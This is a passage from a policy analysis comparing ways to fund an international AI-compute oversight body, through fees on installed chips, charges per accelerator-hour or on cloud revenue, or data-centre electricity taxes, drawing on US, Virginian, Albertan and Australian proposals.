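The installed-chip fee would apply each year to every registered accelerator, including those sold before the levy began. It is based on the stock of chips, which changes more slowly than sales. By the estimate above, about 60 per cent of the stock was less than a year old in mid-2026. If deliveries stopped, a sales charge would raise no more money, but the fee would continue as long as the chips stayed on the registry.

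The owner should pay, since it controls the chip and can show it to an inspector. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. These five companies would have paid about $355 million of the $500 million.

AI developers would mostly pay the levy indirectly, through the price of the computing they rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At $25 per H100-equivalent, the companies renting this hardware to OpenAI would have owed about $44 million. Even if they passed on all of it, the cost would be less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing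 in 2026.

Most of the fee would also come from the US. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that the country has more than 70 per cent of the world's AI computing, so chips located there would account for at least $350 million. Collecting from owners instead of designers therefore does little to reduce the dependence on the US government.

To make it harder for owners to avoid the fee by hiding chips, the chip designer could report the buyer and serial number of each new chip. The buyer would then owe the fee until it reported a resale or proved that it had destroyed the chip. Owners would therefore want to report broken or obsolete chips, and inspectors would learn what had happened to them.

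Before the fee could start, governments would have to trace the owners of the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents already sold through old invoices and customs records, although the oversight body needs to know who owns these chips for its inspections anyway. Some of the chips no longer work. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years but does not explicitly subtract retired ones from its sales totals, so the fee would apply to somewhat fewer chips and be somewhat higher.

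The fee also needs a precise unit. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, cite Epoch for about 20 million AI chips in data centres in August 2026, on course for 200 million by the end of 2028. They refer to chips, but most of Epoch's estimates are in H100-equivalents. A fee per physical chip would be the same for an old accelerator as for a new one several times as fast, and designers would have a reason to build fewer, larger chips. If the 200 million are H100-equivalents, the yearly fee could fall to $2.50.

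### American charges on chips for China

The US government has already charged for AI chip sales twice. In April 2025 it banned Nvidia and AMD from selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip less powerful than the company's best, and a similar AMD chip. In July it announced that it would allow the sales, but it held back the export licences. According to the Tax Policy Center, a US research group, Nvidia's chief executive agreed with President Trump on 6 August to pay the government 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales, and the government issued the licences two days later. AMD accepted the same terms.

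One Wall Street firm estimated that the arrangement would raise about $2 billion, four times the reference budget. That estimate implies sales of about $13 billion. The arrangement shows that chipmakers will accept a rate more than 100 times the one required for the levy when the alternative is to lose a market. It provides less evidence about collection, because the government published few details of how the payments would work. The Tax Policy Center expected more smuggling and sales through intermediaries, but a levy of 0.12 per cent would give firms far less reason to attempt either.

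The second charge is a tariff. In January 2026 Trump (2026), in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, relied on a law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security, known as Section 232. The rate is 25 per cent. The tariff applies to a chip, or a product containing one, that falls in either of two bands, which White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* sets out:

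- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second

The bands fit particular products. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the official fact sheet names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but moves 4,800 gigabytes per second to and from memory, which puts it in the first band. The H100 moves about 3,350 and falls outside the bands. Customs officers can evidently apply a performance test to imported chips, but a levy should set a minimum performance level and no maximum, or the most powerful chips will be exempt.

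The tariff also has wide exemptions, including one for chips for use in US data centres, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors*. Based on the US share of the world's computing, a levy with that exemption would lose more than 70 per cent of its base and would need more than three times the rate to raise the same revenue. Customs would also have to verify where each exempt chip ended up.

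The main target appears to be chips that pass through the US on their way to China. National Law Review warns that companies should expect to pay the 25 per cent duty on H200-class chips they import for re-export to China. Countries often refund import duty when goods leave again, but Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) says no such refund is available for this duty. Without a refund, the duty costs the seller much the same as an export tax.

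Both charges depend on trade that either government can stop. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 excludes revenue from data-centre computing products in China. If the forecast is right, a charge of 15 or 25 per cent on those sales would raise nothing that quarter. The tariff could also become broader. Perkins Coie's *Presidential Action Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* describes a possible second phase with "significant" tariffs, although Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have framework agreements that may reduce their exposure. If a wider tariff took effect, chip buyers would pay it on top of the levy.

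### Constitutional and trade limits

The 15 per cent arrangement has a constitutional problem that a levy could share. Article I of the US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center suggests that the government and the companies avoided the word "tax" for this reason, and doubts that a payment is voluntary if a firm can't get a licence without it.

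Reserving the money for a good purpose would not solve the problem. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax as it applied to exports. The tax was 0.125 per cent of the cargo's value, almost the same rate as the levy, and it paid into a fund for maintaining ports. The Court accepted that the government may charge exporters for services, but only if the charge matches the services they use. A percentage of a chip's price bears no relation to the cost of inspecting the buyer's data centre.

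Despite the ban, Congress could charge owners when they install chips in the US, or tax each installed chip every year. It could probably also tax domestic sales. The ban may not cover a tax on Nvidia's revenue from a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan, because the chip never leaves a US state. Nvidia would have a reason to test that in court, however. If exports from the US had to be exempt, the importing party could collect the charge instead.

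Trade law limits charges on imports. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the US, China, the EU, Taiwan and many other members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) committed to zero tariffs on computers, chips and many of their parts. The agreement includes all three customs headings to which the US tariff applies, 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 (EY, 2026), which cover computer processing units, other computer units and parts. The US therefore has to rely on the WTO's exception for national security. Parties to a halt might use the same exception, but a non-party that exports chips could challenge them.

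A safer design is an internal tax, which WTO rules allow if it treats imported and domestic goods alike. A party would tax every accelerator delivered for use in its territory at the same rate, wherever it was made, and could still collect the tax on imported chips at the border. A fixed charge per H100-equivalent fits this rule well, because Huawei and Nvidia chips of equal computing power would be taxed the same amount, whether in Shanghai or in Texas.

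## Charging accelerator-hours or cloud revenue

A state can also charge for the use of AI chips, either by the accelerator-hour (one chip in use for one hour) or as a percentage of what customers pay. Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, already track both for billing. Companies that run their own chips send no bills for that use, and the choice between the two measures depends mostly on how the law treats these companies.

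### What providers already meter

A customer usually rents a machine with several accelerators, often eight. The provider's software records when the customer takes the machine and gives it back, and the bill is the number of machines times the hours times the hourly price. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) find that every provider has at least this billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They argue that a provider can use such data to work out how much computing a job used, and probably whether it was training or inference, without seeing the customer's code.

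The law has to specify whether the levy applies to the hours a customer reserves or the hours it uses. Suppose a customer reserves 1,000 accelerators for a month but runs jobs on them for only 20 days. The invoice covers the whole month, while the provider's logs show 20 days of use. Reserved hours are easier to prove, because the customer has paid for them and has its own copy of the invoice. A company using its own chips has no invoice, so the nearest equivalent to reserved hours is the time for which its scheduling software assigns each chip to a job.

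The provider converts these hours into H100-equivalent hours by multiplying them by the chip's rating. A thousand H100s running for a day count as 24,000 hours, while a thousand of Google's TPU v7 chips, rated at 2.3, count as 55,200. As with a sales charge, the rating reflects only peak speed. If several customers share a chip, the provider should count each of the chip's hours only once.

### About half a cent an hour

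A year has 8,760 hours, so the yield is:

revenue = chips × 8,760 × share of time in use × rate

If the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 all ran 60 per cent of the time, they would supply about 105 billion hours a year, and the rate for the reference budget would be:

$500 million ÷ 105 billion ≈ 0.48 cents an hour

With the 30 million H100-equivalents estimated for mid-2026, the rate falls to 0.32 cents. The 60 per cent figure is an assumption, and changing it would change the rate considerably.

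| Share of time in use | Rate with 20 million | Rate with 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.71 cents | 0.48 cents |
| 60% | 0.48 cents | 0.32 cents |
| 80% | 0.36 cents | 0.24 cents |

These rates are slightly too low, because chips in warehouses provide no hours to charge for. Only about 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025, which would raise the first rate to 0.59 cents.

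Rental prices vary with the chip, the region and the length of the contract. The reference budget assumes $2 an hour, which seems reasonable given the price of the hardware. An H100 bought for $31,000 and used 60 per cent of the time for four years costs about $1.50 per hour of use, before electricity, the building and staff. At $2, a charge of 0.48 cents an hour adds 0.24 per cent to the rent, and 0.32 cents adds 0.16 per cent. Even if rents fell to $1, the levy would add less than 0.5 per cent.

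A chip in use 60 per cent of the time runs for 5,256 hours a year and would owe $25 at 0.48 cents an hour, the same as the installed-chip fee on the same stock. The two charges differ only when owners use their chips more or less than average. An owner would pay $37.50 per chip if the chips ran 90 per cent of the time, and $12.50 if they ran 30 per cent of the time. An hourly charge is arguably fairer, but someone would have to verify billions of hours instead of a list of chips. It also raises nothing from idle chips, and under a halt inspectors would still have to check that those chips were idle.

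### The advantage of owning a data centre

The levy could be charged on accelerator-hours rented to customers, on all accelerator-hours including the provider's own use, or on the provider's gross revenue. The rates below assume 20 million H100-equivalents in use 60 per cent of the time.

| Base | Main record | What escapes | Needed for $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented hours | Invoices | Companies' use of their own chips | 0.95 cents an hour, if half of all hours are rented |
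| All hours | Invoices and job logs | Undeclared chips and hours | 0.48 cents an hour |
| Gross revenue | Company accounts | Captive use, unless the law gives it a value | 0.24%, with every hour valued at $2 |

A charge on rentals alone is the simplest to administer but also the easiest to avoid. Suppose two AI developers each use 100,000 H100-equivalents for 60 per cent of the year, or about 526 million accelerator-hours. One rents its chips and the other owns them. If the charge covered all hours, each would bear $2.5 million. If it covered only rentals, the developer that rents would bear $5 million, assuming its provider passed on the cost, and the developer that owns its chips would bear nothing.

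At $2 an hour, the renter pays more than $1 billion a year for computing, so it would hardly build a data centre to save $5 million. But it could rewrite its contract. It might lease the machines themselves and hire the provider to look after them, or the provider might run the renter's model and sell the finished answers. The same chips would do the same work in the same building, but the hours would no longer count as rentals. Heim and colleagues see a similar danger for safety rules and argue that an AI company should not be able to escape those rules by describing its computing as internal.

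A levy on revenue has the same problem and two others. A cloud invoice may combine accelerators with storage, ordinary processors and software, so the provider could shift the price onto the parts the levy doesn't cover. A provider that owns part of an AI developer can also charge it less than the market price and profit through its shares instead. An hourly charge avoids these two problems because it doesn't depend on the price.

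A charge on every company's revenue also taxes the same computing more than once. If a developer sells an AI service for $100, pays a cloud provider $60 for the computing, and the provider pays $20 to the company that runs the building, their combined revenue is $180. A 1 per cent charge on all three raises $1.80, while a single company that did everything itself would pay $1. The law should therefore charge each chip's hours once, to the company operating the chip, however many firms resell them.

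Unlike a tax on profits, a charge on revenue or accelerator-hours would raise money from the computing of unprofitable AI companies. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. He lists a tax on data centres' gross receipts separately from a tax on cloud computing. A company that runs its own data centre and sells no cloud services would not owe the cloud tax, but it might owe the gross-receipts tax if the law assigned a value to the computing it uses itself.

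### Senator Wyden's tax on gross receipts

The most detailed plan for taxing revenue comes from Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the US Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax legislation. In August 2026, the committee's Democratic staff published *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, which describes an excise tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators in the US at a "low single-digit rate". Wyden's priority for the money is helping people whom AI harms economically.

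The proposal uses the definition of a data centre in federal energy law. A data centre is a facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information, with environmental controls to keep the equipment working. It may be a separate building or part of a larger one. The definition isn't limited to AI, so a large company that only stored photographs could owe the tax.

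The tax would not cover internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments that serve a firm's own staff, or small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies). An IT department would lose the exclusion if its company sold AI or cloud services. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the proposal does not define "internet infrastructure" or say how small a local operator must be.

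Older equipment would also get relief, except at the largest companies. If a data centre contained $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 per cent. An oversight levy shouldn't include this relief, because inspectors have to check old accelerators as well as new ones.

The operator would pay. This is generally the company that runs and maintains the facility and can sell its services, even if another company owns the building. For captive use, the staff propose "deemed minimum gross receipts", an estimate of what the data centre would have earned from customers:

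deemed receipts = (part of the asset cost + yearly expenses) × (1 + profit markup)

The expenses include rent, wages and electricity, and the markup would reflect returns in the technology industry. The operator compares the result with its actual receipts each year and pays tax on the larger figure. A company that used its whole data centre for its own AI service would therefore still owe tax.

The rule would apply to every data centre owned, leased or run by a "massive" operator, with a suggested threshold of more than $25 billion in data-centre assets, measured at cost. It would also apply to a data centre that sold more than half its services to one company spending at least $2 billion a year on them, so a large AI developer couldn't avoid the rule by having a smaller firm own the building. Control through guarantees or financing would also bring a data centre under the rule.

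The weakness of this method for an oversight levy is that it values computing by its cost. Suppose two operators each run 100,000 equally powerful chips. One buys them for $40,000 each, and the other designs its own and pays $10,000 each. Both spread the price over five years, spend $400 million a year on everything else and add a 20 per cent markup.

| | Buys chips | Designs its own |
|---|---|---|
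| Yearly share of chip cost | $800 million | $200 million |
| Other yearly costs | $400 million | $400 million |
| Markup of 20% | $240 million | $120 million |
| **Deemed receipts** | **$1,440 million** | **$720 million** |

The second operator would pay half as much tax for the same computing power. A higher markup for companies that make their own chips could correct this, but tax officials would have to estimate the profit on chips the companies never sold. Both operators would pay the same under a charge per H100-equivalent hour if they used their chips equally.

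Wyden released a draft bill on 23 October 2026, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The draft still taxes operators and still does not set a rate. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) says that data centres used by hyperscalers would face a higher rate than others. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that even a low rate could push total taxes above a data centre's profit in some parts of the country.

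### The 10 per cent and 2.5 per cent proposals

KJZZ's *Arizona's Sen. Gallego unveils economic plan aimed at wage stagnation* (2026) describes Senator Ruben Gallego's proposal for a 10 per cent tax on data centres to pay for community investment. Mayer Brown specifies that the tax would apply to gross revenue. Neither account defines a data centre or explains how Gallego would value captive use. That omission matters far more at a 10 per cent rate than it would for an oversight levy. A developer that rented $1 billion of computing could face $100 million in tax, enough to make it consider owning the data centre if captive use were exempt.

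Either senator's rate would raise far more than oversight needs. If the US has 70 per cent of the 30 million H100-equivalents, and these run 60 per cent of the time at $2 an hour, their computing is worth about $221 billion a year. A 1 per cent tax would raise $2.2 billion, more than four times the reference budget, and a 10 per cent tax would raise $22 billion. The US share of the reference budget, $350 million, is 0.16 per cent of the same base. If Congress passed either tax, it could reserve a small part of the revenue for the oversight body without a second tax.

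The Australian Academy of Science has proposed a 2.5 per cent levy on the revenues of AI providers, hyperscalers and data-centre operators. Its *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* models the levy on the country's rural levies, which farmers pay to fund shared research. The levy would fund national computing infrastructure and AI research. The academy has separately proposed spending A$200 million a year on high-performance computing and data. The levy could cover that if the taxed revenues came to A$8 billion a year.

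The academy's summary doesn't define a data centre or explain how to value captive use. Charging every company on its list of payers could also tax the same computing several times, as in the $100 example, unless companies can deduct what they pay to others on the list. The rural precedent helps politically because an industry may accept a charge more readily if the money pays for something it uses, but AI companies would probably see less benefit in inspectors than in a supercomputer.

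### After the November elections

The US elections improved the prospects of a data-centre tax, but one remains unlikely in the near future. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Wyden is due to chair the Finance Committee in 2027. Mayer Brown expects members to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress but thinks a separate tax law is unlikely. A data-centre tax could instead become part of a larger bill, such as the renewal of highway spending, which needs over $100 billion in extra revenue, though the money would then go to roads.

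In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), the law firm Akin expects Democrats to hold 55 or 56 Senate seats, so they would need four or five Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Akin considers existing tax breaks an easier target than the excise tax, because some Republicans already support cutting them. It also reports that the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and two colleagues released the data-centre draft with Wyden. The committee's announcement lists those three only as co-sponsors of a separate bill to help workers, so support for the tax may be narrower than Akin suggests.

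Ending tax breaks would not be a good substitute for a levy. A proposal from Senator Mark Warner would stop AI data centres from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the first year. Lautz and colleagues estimate that this would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose money from 2034, because companies would still take the deductions later.

President Trump could also veto a new tax. On 20 November he told communities to collect payments from data centres but not to "shut them off", according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. This suggests he accepts local payments, but it is weaker evidence that he would accept a federal tax, especially one that funds an international body.

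Gallego's plan faces the same Congress as Wyden's, but Gallego won't have a committee chairman's control over the agenda. The US elections don't directly affect the Australian levy, which is still a proposal to a parliamentary inquiry.

### What records the levy needs

An hourly charge needs more detailed records than a tax on revenue, but most of them already exist. For each data centre and each month, the operator should keep:

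- the model, number and serial numbers of its accelerators
- the hours for which customers reserved them or the operator assigned them to its own jobs
- the legal name of each customer, with captive use as a separate entry
- the invoices, or the job logs where there is no invoice

The levy applies to any accelerator above the performance threshold, so the operator doesn't have to record what the chips were calculating and pays the same rate for weather forecasts as for chatbots. Exempting forecasts would save operators half a cent an hour but require officials to classify every job, which is difficult. Warner's bill, for example, defines an AI data centre as one that devotes at least 20 per cent of its use to AI, but Lautz and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain how to measure that share.

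Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries, private companies that keep records or enforce rules on a government's behalf. Airlines already check passengers' identities, and banks keep records to prevent money laundering. A cloud provider could likewise identify its customers and report their total computing use. Its reports would be less reliable for computing it uses itself, because nobody outside the company sees its internal job logs, whereas a customer can contradict a false invoice.

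Inspectors could compare those logs with the site's electricity use, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. Operators would also have little incentive to cheat. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents would save about $250,000 a year by hiding a tenth of its hours. But even occasional cheating would make the logs less useful to inspectors looking for forbidden training. If inspectors couldn't trust an operator's reported hours, the law could charge the operator as if its chips ran all year, with a reduction for any hours it proved they were idle.

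New US rules may give providers another reason to keep customer records. AP reports that on 16 November 2026 the Trump administration issued restrictions on remote access to advanced American chips and servers, to limit China's ability to train its best models on them. Remote access lets a company use chips in another country over a network, without importing hardware. A provider can hardly enforce such a restriction without knowing who its customers are and which chips they use.

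The rules would still be a weak foundation for the levy. A restriction aimed at Chinese users gives providers no obvious reason to record American customers' hours or their own. If China joined the halt, it would be unlikely to accept a system of records designed to keep its companies out. Such duties can also disappear easily. Executive Order 14110, which Heim and colleagues use as their case study, directed the government to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The law creating the levy should therefore require the records itself.

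### Customer confidentiality

A customer's accelerator-hours can reveal its plans. If a developer's usage rose from 50,000 accelerators to 200,000 in March, a competitor could guess that the developer had started a large project and roughly when it would finish. Governments have similar worries about their own computing. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight of cloud providers could affect American companies' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies, which may not want another country's officials to see what they rent.

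An operator could file a tax return that gives only a monthly total of H100-equivalent hours for each data centre, and keep customers' names and job records on its own premises. Tax auditors would visit, choose a sample of invoices and logs, and check them against the total. The oversight body would receive the site totals to compare with its own measurements of power use, but it wouldn't need the invoices.

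Reporting only totals does little to protect confidentiality when a data centre has only one customer, as many of the largest may. The oversight body could delay publication by a year and combine sites in its public reports, but its inspectors would still see the current figures. Some inspectors would be citizens of countries whose companies compete with the customer. The agreement would need penalties for leaks, and operators might reasonably ask to exclude inspectors who had recently worked for a competitor.

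Heim and colleagues also suggest research into confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data while processing it and can prove selected facts about a job without revealing the rest. A customer might use it to show that a job was inference while keeping its model secret. This would help inspectors more than the tax office, which only has to count accelerator-hours.

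## Charging data-centre electricity

Utilities already bill each data centre by the megawatt-hour (the energy a one-megawatt load uses in an hour), so a charge on electricity does not require records of customers or jobs. The utility and the data centre both have a reason to check the meter reading, since an error costs one of them money.

A large data centre also can't be moved quickly, even when the companies using it change. Valenti (2026), in *The Intelligence Dividend*, an individual's essay rather than an official plan, cites the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Investors own the buildings, Crusoe operates the campus, Oracle supplies the chips and OpenAI rents them. Oracle and OpenAI later shelved an expansion there, and Microsoft stepped in to lease capacity. A tax collected from tenants would have had to follow these changes, unlike one collected at the electricity meter. Valenti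 concedes that companies can build their next data centre anywhere, so he wants a rate too low to influence where they build.

### What the meter misses

A data centre's electricity meter doesn't separate AI from other work in the same building, and even with perfect records, people would still disagree about what counts as AI. Faivre and Cen give the example of a search engine, whose results indirectly generate data that developers use to train models.

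Valenti would charge only sites whose main equipment is AI accelerators, and would identify them from an inventory of chips rather than from the operator's description. This is simple for a building full of accelerators. In a mixed building, officials could estimate the AI share of the electricity from the number of chips and their rated power, but the levy would then in effect be a charge on chips. If the chip registry is good enough for this estimate, a fee on installed chips is easier.

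The meter also counts electricity used for cooling and other overheads. Suppose the computers at two sites each use 100 megawatts, and overheads add 10 megawatts at the first site and 50 at the second. The second site would pay 36 per cent more in levy for the same computing. This rewards efficient cooling but penalises sites in hot climates. A separate meter on the computers would avoid the problem, but it would usually belong to the operator instead of the utility.

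Newer chips also do more work per megawatt-hour. The table compares Nvidia's H100 with its B200, from the next generation, using the maximum power in Nvidia's specifications.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| Maximum power | 700 watts | about 1,000 watts |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 2.3 |
| Electricity per H100-equivalent hour | 0.70 kWh | 0.44 kWh |
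| Charge at $1 per megawatt-hour | 0.070 cents | 0.044 cents |

The electricity charge on the same amount of computing falls by 37 per cent from one chip generation to the next. An operator that replaced its H100s with B200s and used the same amount of electricity could do about 60 per cent more computing for the same charge. Total revenue can still grow if companies add chips quickly enough. But the owner of old chips would pay more than the owner of new chips with the same computing capacity, although both need the same inspection.

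### About $1 per megawatt-hour

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 485 million megawatt-hours. The rate that raises the reference budget is:

$500 million ÷ 485 million ≈ $1.03 per megawatt-hour

Most of this money would come from computing that has nothing to do with AI. Utilities don't measure the AI share, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If each used one kilowatt on average, including its share of the server and the cooling, they would use 140 TWh in a year, or 29 per cent of the data-centre total. The assumed one kilowatt is more than an H100's maximum, to cover this other equipment, but it may be too high because newer chips need less power for the same computing and few chips run at full power all year. The share for 2025 as a whole would also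 be lower, because many of the chips arrived during the year.

The last column below compares each rate with an assumed industrial power price of $80 per megawatt-hour, which is near the recent US average.

| What the levy covers | Electricity | Needed for $500 million | Share of power price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | $1.03 | 1.3% |
| AI only, if 40% of the total | 194 TWh | $2.58 | 3.2% |
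| AI only, if 30% | 146 TWh | $3.44 | 4.3% |
| AI only, if 20% | 97 TWh | $5.15 | 6.4% |

Some large sites pay less for power. Valenti estimates that Abilene will spend about half a billion dollars a year on nine to ten TWh of electricity, or a little over $50 per megawatt-hour. A charge of $3.44 per megawatt-hour would add between 6 and 7 per cent to that bill. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. If an H100-equivalent uses one kilowatt, the charge would add about a third of a cent to the $2 it costs to rent one for an hour.

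Charging every data centre is easier because nobody has to define AI. But if AI accounts for 30 per cent of the electricity, other users would pay $350 million of the $500 million. A bank, for example, could reasonably object to paying for inspections of AI companies.

### Virginia's tax on consumption

Virginia, which has more large data centres than any other US state, began taxing their electricity on 1 July 2026. Faivre and Cen describe the tax as apparently the first in the US tied directly to data-centre electricity use. It came out of a budget dispute in which the state Senate wanted to repeal a sales-tax exemption for the industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed the repeal,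 and that lawmakers agreed to keep the exemption and tax electricity instead.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per megawatt-hour. This is more than ten times the rate that would fund the reference budget if all data centres paid it. The tax applies to facilities that mainly store, manage and process data and have equipment for at least one megawatt of power and cooling. Facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications are exempt. The law does not distinguish between AI and other computing.

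Several companies may own, run and occupy the same data centre, so the law makes whoever is responsible for the utility account liable for the tax. The supplier shows it as a separate line on the bill, and the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, collects it monthly.

The state keeps at most $600 million a year from the tax and refunds any excess, less administrative costs, to data centres in proportion to what they paid. This one state's cap is larger than the whole reference budget, but reaching it at this rate would require taxing 54.5 TWh a year. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports a Harvard estimate that the state's 142 hyperscale sites used 21.4 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025, which would yield $235 million. The tax also covers smaller sites, and the industry has grown since then, so the shortfall may be smaller.

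State officials told a budget committee that the tax should have raised about $100 million in its first two months, but the state collected about $26 million (Scott, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, 2026). WVTF's *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (2026) attributes part of the shortfall to utilities with older payment systems. Once those utilities had paid in full, the first collection would total $90 million or more.

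Schmidt (2026), in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*, reports that the tax had raised $91.4 million by the end of October, including $66.5 million received that month. October's receipts probably included some late payments. At this rate, the tax would raise about $550 million a year if the total covers only July and August, or about $370 million if it also covers September. An international levy could face the same delay wherever utilities have to change their billing systems, so the oversight body shouldn't plan to spend a full year's revenue in the first year.

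Virginia still gives data centres a large tax break. Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026) reports that the sales-tax exemption saved them an average of $811.5 million a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The business it attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, so the net cost was $632.1 million, slightly more than the new tax can raise.

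The revenue pays for education and healthcare. In the opinion column *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, Yancey (2026) warns that this could give the state a stake in having more data centres built. The limit on revenue should weaken that incentive, because once the state has collected $600 million, further growth brings in no more money from this tax.

An oversight levy could copy the refunds in Virginia's tax. At a rate of $1.25 per MWh instead of $1.03, a base of 485 TWh would bring in about $606 million, and states could refund the $106 million that the oversight body didn't need. Even if electricity use were 15 per cent lower than forecast, the levy would cover the budget. However, Virginia's tax expires after two years, and a permanent inspectorate would need funding for much longer.

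### Alberta's levy on equipment

In the Canadian province of Alberta, electricity determines which data centres pay a levy and at what rate, but the amount depends mainly on the cost of their equipment. The Government of Alberta's *Data Centre Levy* explains that data centres pay little corporate tax there, and that the province has no sales tax or property tax on machinery, which are the usual ways to raise money from them elsewhere in North America.

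The levy comes from the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025). It applies to a data centre with an electricity capacity of at least 75 megawatts, and the formula is:

levy = (45% × cost of equipment under four years old + 15% × cost of older equipment) × rate

The levy rate can be as high as 2 per cent. A data centre running entirely on grid power might have C$2 billion of equipment under four years old and C$400 million of older equipment. Its weighted cost would be C$900 million for the newer equipment plus C$60 million for the older, so the levy at 2 per cent would be C$19.2 million a year.

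Alberta changed the rate in March 2026, before any payment was due. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026) bases the rate on how much electricity a site takes from the grid. The Government of Alberta (2026) describes the change as a clarification that power from other sources can qualify for a zero rate. If the example site generated half the electricity it used, its average rate would be about 1 per cent and it would owe C$9.6 million.

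Because the formula starts from cost, it favours companies that make their own chips, as Wyden's deemed receipts do. Alberta partly corrects for this by using market value when an operator buys equipment from a related company for less than it is worth. Officials would still have to estimate a market value for chips that nobody else can buy.

Operators can subtract the levy from their provincial corporate income tax and carry any unused credit forward for seven years. The table shows, in millions of Canadian dollars, how this credit affects the C$19.2 million in one year.

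| Income tax before the credit | Credit used | Income tax after the credit | Levy plus income tax | Gain for the province |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 30 | 0 |

The levy therefore works as a minimum tax, raising new money only from companies with too little taxable profit to owe enough income tax already. Even the gains in the first two rows could shrink later if the company became profitable and used its remaining credit. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, many operators report tax losses for years because they can deduct equipment costs quickly, so some credits may expire unused.

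With a credit like this, an oversight body could receive the full C$19.2 million while the data centre paid nothing extra. In the case shown in the table's last row, the province would send the levy abroad and lose the same amount in income tax, so its other taxpayers would in effect fund the inspectors. Governments could accept that, but they would have to stop describing the levy as a charge on the industry. If an oversight levy is meant to make AI companies pay, it shouldn't be creditable against income tax.

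Alberta also collects its levy late. The 2025 act gives operators 14 months after the end of each calendar year to file and pay, so the 2026 levy isn't due until the end of February 2028. Monthly billing, as in Virginia, would be much better for meeting an inspectorate's payroll.

### Warren's excise and Valenti's royalty

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a federal excise tax on data centres that would rise with their energy use. Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb* that Warren wants to invest the proceeds in people and help families with higher electricity bills. The article gives no rate or size threshold, so the revenue is hard to estimate. The Harvard study attributes about a quarter of US data-centre electricity to Virginia, which implies roughly 86 TWh nationally for the sites it covers. For scale, taxing that amount at Virginia's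 rate would raise about $940 million a year, nearly twice the reference budget.

Valenti proposes charging utility account holders $2 to $5 per megawatt-hour for AI facilities above 25 megawatts. The money, along with revenue from a separate charge on very large company profits, would go into a permanent fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend.

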